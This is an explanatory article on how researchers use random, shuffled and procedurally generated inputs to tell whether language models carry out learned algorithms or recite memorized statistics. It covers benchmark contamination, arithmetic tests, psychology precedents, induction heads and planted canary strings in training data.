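# Using random and synthetic inputs to separate learned algorithms from memorized statistics

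## Why test a model on inputs it cannot have seen

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a short run of digits or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Models learn by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers train the model on a body of text called the training corpus. For the largest models, it contains trillions of tokens and includes much of the public web, along with books and code.

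A model trained to fit a corpus may answer a question correctly because it carries out a procedure that works for any question of that kind, or because the corpus contained the answer or something close enough to make the right words likely. The training objective does not determine which. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for fitting its training data does not specify what it should do with data it has never seen. The same systems recite passages of their training text word for word and also solve tasks for which they had few or no examples. Anyone who relies on the output needs to know whether an answer was recited, because a recited answer is a poor guide to how the model will do on the next question.

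Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, suffer from this more than most tests do. Many of them are on public websites, so test questions, or close copies of them, end up in models' training data, a problem called contamination. One symptom is that when researchers hide an answer option in a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, leading commercial models fill it in far more often than chance would allow, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe a milder form, in which the training data contains many problems of the same type as the test. A model that has seen only three school mathematics problems of one type may have to work out the fourth, whereas a model that has seen ten thousand can answer the next by completing a familiar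 pattern.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a given question was in a model's training corpus. Developers seldom publish their corpora, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) predicts that most modern models have trained on too much data for statistical tests to determine reliably whether an average text was included. So researchers often use synthetic probes, which are tests with inputs made artificially so that the training text cannot supply the answers. Natural data, by contrast, is the text and tasks that people produce for their own purposes.

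### Two explanations of a right answer

A model that answers correctly may have learned an algorithm, a procedure that gives right answers across a whole class of inputs, whatever their content. It may instead have memorized statistics, meaning training examples or regularities of the training text, such as which words tend to follow which. Regularities can lead to a right answer even when the model has stored no matching example. Nwadike and colleagues cite a multiple-choice question about where Sammy, who wanted to go where the people were, might go. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.

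A model can answer familiar inputs correctly by using a learned algorithm or by relying on memorized statistics, so a high score on a well-known benchmark does little to distinguish the two. If the model has learned an algorithm, it should be about as accurate on new inputs that are no harder, and it should make more mistakes on inputs that take more work. If it relies on memorized statistics, its accuracy should fall as inputs become less like those common in the training data, and its wrong answers should often be right answers to more common questions.

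GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave an example of that last pattern. It correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with 99999999. When researchers shortened the second number to 8765432, it still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) offers a guess that the first sum appears many times on the internet and the second does not. This fits a broader finding in the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) that models of that period were more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers occurred more often in text corpora.

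A model can use both a learned algorithm and memorized statistics. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorized noisy training examples and traced the internal connections that produced their answers. The connections behind the general computation appeared to be a subset of those behind the memorized answers, so the memorization was built on top of the general procedure. The sensible question is therefore which of the two explains a model's answers on a particular test.

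### A worked example: adding twelve-digit numbers

There are 9 × 10¹¹ twelve-digit numbers, and so 8.1 × 10²³ ordered pairs of them. A corpus of 10¹⁴ tokens would cover only about one pair in eight billion, even if every token recorded a different sum. If a model correctly adds nearly all of a thousand pairs drawn at random, stored sums cannot explain its accuracy.

Memorization is harder to rule out with short numbers, because there are only a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, therefore searched the training data for its three-digit test problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. This search is unnecessary with twelve-digit numbers, because there are too many pairs for the training data to contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

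Correct sums could still come from a partial rule of thumb. A model usually writes a sum from the left, so it must choose each digit before working through the columns to the right, any of which may affect the carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models including Gemma and Mistral tended to add correctly only when the next column alone determined the carry. If that column adds up to ten or more, there is a carry, and if it adds up to eight or less, there is none. If it adds up to nine, the carry depends on columns further right.

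Suppose a model had only this rule and in effect tossed a coin whenever two digits added up to nine. Two random digits do so one time in ten, and the coin is wrong half the time, so each of the eleven columns left of the units has a probability of about 0.05 of being wrong. The model would then get the whole sum right with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 57 percent, a respectable score on sums that no corpus contains, even though it cannot really add. On 283,617,405,926 + 716,382,594,074, where the carry runs from the units through every column, the same rule would succeed about once in 2,000 tries. Random inputs can therefore rule out stored sums, but detecting a rule of thumb, of the sort that researchers have also found inside models doing arithmetic, requires deliberately choosing cases on which the rule fails.

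A model that does poorly on long sums may still have learned an algorithm that it carries out unreliably. All the frontier models tested in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) did poorly as the numbers grew longer, but most of their mistakes were of two kinds. Either the model shifted one of the numbers out of line, or it got a carry wrong in a borderline column, one adding up to nine or ten. These made up 87.9 percent of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's (newer models have since replaced all three). If each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the carry errors largely fit this formula. At *p* = 0.02, that probability is 90 percent for five such columns and 67 percent for twenty. The errors therefore look more like occasional mistakes in carrying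 out a general procedure than like sums missing from a memorized set.

### How researchers make new inputs

The random pairs above are one of three common kinds of artificial input, which differ in how much of the natural data they keep.

| Kind | How researchers make it | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | A draw by chance from a stated distribution, such as tokens picked uniformly from the vocabulary | The individual tokens and the stated distribution | Grammar, meaning, and any tendency of one word to follow another |
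| Shuffled input | Natural material in a random order | The parts, and how often each occurs | The arrangement |
| Procedurally generated input | A program writes a problem from rules or a template and computes the correct answer alongside | The structure of the task and, with a template, its wording | The particular names and numbers, and with them any stored answer |

How an input is made matters more than what it is called. Shuffling a document's sentences leaves each sentence intact, while shuffling its words preserves little besides the vocabulary. If a template is already common in the corpus, filling it with new numbers tests whether the model's answer changes with the numbers, but not whether the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

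Many people also use "synthetic" for text written by another language model, including test questions. These questions do not work as synthetic probes. The model that wrote them learned from much the same web text as the model under test, so they tend towards common phrasings and may reproduce published problems outright. The answer key can also be wrong, because no program computes the answers from the rules that produced the questions. The argument from twelve-digit addition depends on knowing both the procedure and the number of possible questions, and we know neither when a language model writes the questions.

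### Reading a success and reading a failure

A correct answer is evidence against a stored answer only if the input was new, and researchers have to show that it was. There are so many possible sums of twelve-digit numbers that a random one is almost certainly new. The case is much weaker for a famous puzzle with renamed characters, because the model may recognize the puzzle and reuse the old solution with the names swapped. Even when the input is certainly new, a correct answer rules out a stored answer, but the model may still have used a shortcut. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that high accuracy on grammar tests does not establish the corresponding competence unless the researchers have controlled for shallow heuristics.

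A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the new input may be more difficult than the original or oddly formatted, or the scoring may reject an answer that is right in substance. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. Similarly, a model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

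In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgments, each with a more demanding and a less demanding evaluation method. The more demanding methods gave lower scores throughout, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A small model's failure on an artificial task is therefore especially weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

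The extra demand can be one that people would hardly notice. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss analogy problems that also required counting, so a poor score may reflect difficulty with the counting rather than the analogy. They also point to limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot in general carry out a procedure whose number of steps grows with the input, whereas a model that writes intermediate steps can continue for as long as the problem needs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of such steps before answering, through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. If a test requires a reasoning model to answer immediately, the model may fail because it could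 not write those steps.

A model's failure on the synthetic version of a task is informative if the synthetic and original versions are equally hard apart from familiarity. This condition, matched difficulty, is often hard to achieve because changing a problem's content tends to also change its length, its division into tokens or the number of steps in its solution.

### Precedents in psychology

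Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to study memorization without the associations that poetry and prose carry. He made about 2,300 syllables, each a vowel sound between two consonants, arranged them randomly into series, and memorized the series. He then measured how much he had retained by how much effort it took to relearn them. Forgetting was fast at first and then slow. Relearning took about half the original effort after an hour, two-thirds after a day, and four-fifths after a month. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports a similar curve from one subject who spent 70 hours on the task.

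Ebbinghaus's nonsense syllables were imperfect test material. Some series were much easier to learn than others, and he suspected the influence of his mother tongue, which favors certain combinations of letters. Learning the syllables was also very different from ordinary learning. He learned stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan* with roughly a tenth of the repetitions he estimated he would need for the same number of nonsense syllables.

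Jean Berko's 1958 test is closer to the question about language models. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko wrote that a child who says "witches" may have memorized the plural, but a child who says "gutches" must have a rule, because "gutch" is an invented word. Berko showed children between four and seven a picture of a birdlike creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and asked for the missing word. Ninety-one percent said "wugs". The same proportion could form "glasses", yet only 36 percent produced "tasses" from the invented word "tass", and most confidently said "two tass". These children had a rule for only part of the English plural, and testing them on "glasses" alone would not have shown this, because they had memorized that word. "Glasses" and "tasses" need the same ending after nearly the same sound, so the two words are very closely matched in difficulty.

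In chess, a test on artificial input gave evidence of memory instead. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position and then asked them to rebuild it. On positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's skill at real chess was still genuine, but the master's memory for the board evidently relied on stored groups of pieces that recur in play, which Chase and Simon called chunks.

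The experiment had only three players, too few to reliably detect a small effect, and it missed one. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest. If only chance were at work, the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) would be .0017, the same as that of at least 12 heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin. On random boards, players recalled about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale of chess ratings, compared with about five on real positions.

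*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples from fields including chess, music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of shuffled material was .41, or .29 after correcting for unpublished weak results. Sala and Gobet attribute it to familiar chunks that appear by chance even in random arrangements, which experts recognize more often because they have stored more of them. Stored patterns can therefore produce a small advantage on shuffled material without any general skill.

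## Repeated random tokens and the attention heads that copy

In a string of random tokens, no token makes any other more likely, so the patterns a language model memorized in training give it almost no help in predicting the next one. If the string repeats, the model can predict the second copy, but only by finding where each token occurred before and copying what followed it. Researchers use repeated random strings to locate the parts of a model that do this copying.

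### How two attention heads complete a pattern

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the context (the text so far), and every layer adds another vector to it. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

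An attention head is a component that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several of them side by side. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. At every position, a head computes two short vectors, a query and a key. The share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j* is

share(*i*, *j*) = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*)

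where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* their length, and *m* runs over position *i* and everything before it. The shares add up to 1. The head then adds to position *i* a blend of information from the positions it attends to, in proportion to these shares. Queries and keys thus determine where a head reads, and a separate set of weights determines what it passes on.

Suppose the context is "plum desk seven plum". Two attention heads in different layers can together continue it with "desk". *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps on a similar string.

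1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and adds that token's identity. The vector at "desk" now holds the information that "plum" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes its query at the final "plum" from the token itself, and its keys from the information about what came before. The key at "desk" matches the query, so the head attends to "desk".
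3. The induction head copies the identity of "desk" to the output, which raises the logit of "desk".

The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. No step depends on which tokens A and B are, so the rule is a small, clean example of a learned algorithm.

One head cannot do this alone, because its attention depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and the vector at "desk" contains nothing about "plum" until another head adds it. One-layer transformers therefore do not form induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change became much better at using their context, whereas ordinary one-layer models never did.

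### Why the tokens have to be random

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence. Random tokens are useful here because the statistics of natural text can't help the model predict the first half. The loss on each prediction is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the best strategy for the first half is to give every token the same probability, for a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token. Any preference the model has learned from natural text can only raise the average loss.

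In the second half, a model that copies perfectly has a loss of about 10.8 nats on the first token, because it has no signal that the repeat is starting, and close to zero on the rest. When the repeated sequence is 50 tokens long, the total loss is at least 541 nats on average in the first half and can be as low as 11 in the second. There is little ambiguity about what to copy, because only about 2 percent of 50-token draws contain a duplicate.

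In natural text, a model that continues the second "Harry" in a story with "Potter" may be copying from the context or may have memorized the pair in training. Olsson and colleagues also worried that a head might attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next, without matching the current token to an earlier occurrence. In ordinary prose, such a head would look much like an induction head. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible continuation than another, so attending this way would not improve predictions.

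### Scoring the heads

Olsson and colleagues compute the prefix-matching score on 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and the rarest, repeated four times after a start-of-text marker. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives from each token to the tokens that came right after the same token in earlier repeats. To compute the copying score, they feed in 25 random tokens and find which logits the head's output directly raises. They then compare the increase for the token the head attends to with the increase for all the tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both scores are averaged over ten sequences, and an induction head scores high on both.

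Fittschen and colleagues repeat a sequence of 128 random tokens once and put the chance score at 1/128, or about 0.008. An untrained model scored about 0.006. They count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) scored Llama-3-8B with 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3 percent of its heads, or some 30 of the 1,024, scored 0.3 or more, with the highest reaching 0.98.

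A head that always attends a fixed distance back could also score well if that distance happens to suit the length of the repeated string. Varying the length rules this out. Olsson and colleagues also found independent support for the score in small models without the feed-forward layers that transformers normally have between attention layers. In these models, the score agreed well with a measure computed from the heads' weights. For larger models, Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the score is a proxy, and that only an analysis of the mechanism itself could confirm that a high-scoring head is a true induction head.

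### From small models to large ones

A model's predictions on natural text usually improve as it gets further into a document. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* calls this in-context learning and measures it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The paper's larger hypothesis is that induction heads, or heads with a similar but looser mechanism, produce most of this improvement.

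"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that in-context learning appeared abruptly, early in training, across 34 transformers. It rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. The models also began to make the mistakes expected of a copying rule. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, so a copying rule would predict "Dursley" again. After the change, the models were worse at predicting that "Potter".

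Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. Perhaps this is when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. To test causation, the researchers disabled heads one at a time. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the tests showed that induction heads contributed to in-context learning, but only suggested that they accounted for most of it. The researchers did not disable heads in their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each during training. For these models, they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

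In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. While the model processed a translated sentence, this head attended to the words in the original that were due to be translated next. Another head, with a score of 0.94, was given invented lines in which a number stood for a combination of categories, such as a month and a fruit. It gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. Heads that copy random tokens can evidently do more than copy, but these examples were selected, so they are weak evidence of how common such heads are.

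Even in small models, the literal rule doesn't fully explain what an induction head does. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple approximation of the rule. This recovered about 65 percent of the performance that the model lost when he disabled the head. Extending the approximation to also match two preceding tokens recovered another 10 percent, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

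Fittschen and colleagues tested whether a circuit containing no information about language could help with natural text. They wrote an induction circuit by hand into a 12-layer model with otherwise random weights. They based the circuit on a few statistics measured on random tokens in a trained model, but copied none of that model's weights. After the new model had trained on 30 million words of English, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights alone. Starting instead from a network already trained on 100 million words of English, with the parts tied to its vocabulary reset, gave 70.9, so the hand-built circuit helped about as much as the earlier English training. With more training, the benefit of that earlier training faded, because models that started from random weights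 also formed induction heads.

Crosbie and Shutova provided causal evidence for larger models by measuring few-shot learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with those heads' average outputs on other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In three of the seven tasks, Llama-3-8B had to label strings of letters as following a pattern or not, using the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". In the other four, it had to label pairs of words by category, such as a fruit with an animal.

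| Task and number of examples | All heads working | Top 1% of heads disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, as in X H X H (10) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion, as in V D D D (10) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding, as in X B V B X (10) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels (10) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
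| Word pairs, four labels (20) | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50 with two labels and 25 with four. Disabling about ten of the 1,024 heads removed most of the model's ability to do the letter tasks.

The effect carried over to natural sentences, though less evenly. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much more accurate the model was with ten examples than with none. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, disabling the top 1 percent of heads removed 63.8 percent of this improvement, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. On a sentiment task, disabling the top heads made the model do worse with examples than without them. A hate-speech task was the exception, with no clear difference between disabling top heads and disabling random ones.

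### Copying words and copying meanings

A random sequence contains no words or phrases, so it can only reveal heads that copy token by token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) suspected that models also copy in larger units. For instance, a model might copy "windowpane" as a whole word, even though the word may consist of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane".

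To find heads that carry whole words, they wrote prompts in which random tokens preceded a multi-token word and were then repeated. They took one head's output from such a prompt and inserted it into another prompt whose first half was unrelated. If this raised the probability of the word's second token before the model had produced the first, the head was probably carrying the entire word. They got the random tokens by shuffling tokens from real documents rather than sampling from the vocabulary, which contains some tokens that a model has hardly seen in training.

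The procedure found two largely separate groups of heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the next word was "windowpane", heads that copy single tokens attended to "window", as the induction rule requires. Heads that copy whole words, which the researchers call concept induction heads, attended to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning.

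Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group while the model continued lists of words:

- With the token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms.
- With the concept heads disabled, translation, synonyms and antonyms suffered, and verbatim copying did not.
- Copying English words survived either intervention, because either group of heads can do it.

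The separation was weaker for single-token words, and disabling token-copying heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models.

With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moving phrases around. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line version instead. Feucht and colleagues also moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, and the model then produced the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese.

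This limits what repeated random tokens can show about ordinary text. A model that lost the ability to repeat them might still copy English well, and the probe would miss the heads responsible. The two kinds of head overlap somewhat, since some concept heads have prefix-matching scores of up to 0.20, well above chance but below the usual threshold.

### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Besides the heads that carry whole words, a model may have heads that carry a description of the task. A function vector is a set of numbers extracted from a few heads while a model reads examples of a task. When researchers add it to a prompt without useful examples, the model performs the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

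One study identified induction heads by running models on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. To identify function-vector heads, it used prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. It then replaced each head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top 2 percent of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. The two scores were still related, with function-vector heads at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction in most models.

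When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's result. But in models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads had about the same effect as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Much of what earlier experiments had attributed to induction was probably due to heads that performed both functions.

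They also repeated the test with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This time, in models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads thus seem to matter more for predicting running text than for learning a task from examples, and calling both "in-context learning" had hidden this difference.

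One of Crosbie and Shutova's results seems to conflict with this explanation. They blocked only the attention that follows the induction pattern, and accuracy on the letter tasks fell almost as far as when they disabled the heads entirely. On the repetition task with ten examples, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 65.3 percent, compared with 59.7 percent when the same heads were disabled. But in these tasks, blocking the pattern stops the heads from reading the labels of earlier examples, so a head that used those labels for some other purpose would lose them too. The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement, because the right label, "Foo" or "Bar", is always somewhere in the prompt for a head to copy, while the answer to a translation or antonym question usually is not.

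Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training. In the Pythia models, a family with public training snapshots, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Several heads went from high induction scores to high function-vector scores, and none went the other way. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, a model could have needed induction heads to learn a skill that no longer depends on them. Testing this would require removing induction heads in the middle of training.

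### A mechanism can be present without being relied on

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models on the probe itself. During training on natural text, they inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, a snippet came before about half of the natural passages, and this proportion then fell steadily to zero. They compared models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters trained this way with models trained on natural text alone using the same amount of computation.

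They report that the snippets reliably increased the activity of induction heads, but their layer-by-layer scores are more mixed. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers with the snippets than without, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks. Few-shot performance did not consistently improve at any size. Differences on standard benchmarks were negligible, and on a set of simple tasks such as capitalizing a word, the natural-text model was clearly the best at 1 billion parameters. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting natural text, raising perplexity from 14.1 to 14.9 at the largest size.

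Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. On the simple tasks, the scores of the models trained only on natural text fell by 22.6, 14.6 and 19.5 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. The scores of the models trained with the copying snippets fell by 4.9, 10.3 and 14.5 percent. The snippets had apparently produced copying heads that the models did not need much, perhaps because several heads could do the same job. The figures for the smallest model should be treated with some caution, because disabling random heads in its natural-text version raised the score by 17 percent, which suggests a noisy measurement. Some of the difference in performance may also arise because the snippets displaced natural text.

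A mechanism can also become less visible while the ability improves. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, describe a transformer with an extra output component that points to an earlier position in the context and proposes the token found there. The final probabilities are a mixture,

*p* = (1 − *λ*) *p*(ordinary) + *λ* *p*(copy)

where the model learns from ordinary training how large *λ* should be at each step. They trained such models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, alongside ordinary transformers of the same size, and gave both a random sequence repeated once.

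At a total length of 128 tokens, the Copy-Paste models copied better than the ordinary ones despite having 4 induction heads rather than 13 to 15, so ranking the models by their number of induction heads would have given the wrong order. The extra component had taken over much of the copying. At 2,048 tokens, Copy-Paste models with full or partly full attention still predicted the second half almost perfectly. The ordinary transformer with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats per token, even though the text was well within the length it had trained on. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in a million, whereas a uniform guess would have given it one in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8 nats.

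The random sequence also doesn't show how often copying is useful. Godey and Artzi found that about 60 percent of the tokens in a large corpus of educational web pages had occurred earlier in the same 4,000-token context. Many of these must be words like "the", which a model can predict without copying, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on how often copying is useful.

A high prefix-matching score across strings of different lengths is therefore good evidence that a model has a copying mechanism that works for any tokens. Testing how much the model relies on that mechanism requires disabling the high-scoring heads on natural text and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from disabling random heads in the same layers. Yin and Steinhardt's results imply that the test should also leave enabled any heads that have another function.

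## Random strings planted in training data

In the experiments above, the model had to copy a random string from its prompt. Researchers also put random strings in the training data and later check whether the model can predict them. Because a random string has no pattern to learn, a model that predicts one much better than chance must have stored at least part of it.

### Networks that fit random labels

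Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on randomly chosen labels. One network had about 1.65 million parameters and learned from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the randomly labeled training images and 9.78 percent on test images, where guessing would give 10 percent. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reached 100 percent on the training images but scored 85.75 percent on the test images. Training accuracy therefore did not show whether a network had learned something about images or had only memorized labels.

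A larger network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million labels assigned at random from 1,000 categories. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, networks still fitted every label, but their test accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of random labels grew. The networks had evidently learned from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones.

One traditional explanation of why networks do well on new data was that they can in effect represent only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment counts against this because such networks would have failed to fit random labels. A network can have ample capacity to memorize and still learn something general from natural data.

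### Planted secrets and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to language models because they were concerned that a model trained on private messages might reveal them. They planted random sequences, which they called canaries, in the training text, such as "The random number is 281265017". The model was small even for its time, with about 600,000 parameters, and the rest of its training text was 5 megabytes of financial news.

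The probability a model gives to one string is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the model and on the wording. Carlini and colleagues therefore ranked the planted number among all the numbers they could have planted, from most to least probable, and defined

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit strings, and the planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂ 10⁹ − log₂ 1, or about 29.9 bits, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 it would have been 19.9 bits, and halfway down the list it would have been 1 bit. Because the number was random, a model that had never seen it would be equally likely to put it at any rank. The probability of an exposure of at least *e* bits by chance is therefore about 2⁻ᵉ, which is one in a billion for first place.

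The runner-up, 281265117, differs from the planted number in one digit, and the model assigned it about a fifteenth of the probability. Still, a user who typed "The random number is" would probably not have seen the planted number, because the most likely next digit was 0. A search through the most probable continuations found it. Exposure can therefore detect memorization that ordinary use of a model would not reveal.

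On a small sample of the news text, exposure peaked at the tenth pass through the data, which was also when the model predicted unseen text best. This suggests that the memorization did not come from training for too long. Carlini and colleagues then looked for secrets that nobody had planted, in the emails of employees of the energy company Enron. They extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers from models trained on those emails. Memorization was weaker with much larger training sets. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, a canary planted 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10.

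### How much a model can store

Exposure describes one string at a time. To measure the total, *How much do language models memorize?* uses the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text *x* the probability *p*(*x*), a program using the model can encode the text in −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits. The researchers compare this with the code length under a reference model, which stands for knowledge of how such texts arise in general. If *q*(*x*) is the reference model's probability, then

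unintended memorization of *x* = max(0, log₂ *p*(*x*) − log₂ *q*(*x*))

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a text and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has 30 bits of unintended memorization of it. Any other information the trained model has about the text counts as generalization, information about the process that produced the data. Suppose the training data includes the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do arithmetic would already give the answer a high probability, so little of it would count as unintended memorization.

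Uniformly random tokens have a perfect reference model, which natural text lacks, and they contain nothing to generalize. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the total a model stored rose and then leveled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

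At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 of these sequences. If it trained on 51,000, it could store only about 70 bits of each on average, a tenth of the sequence. Increasing numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

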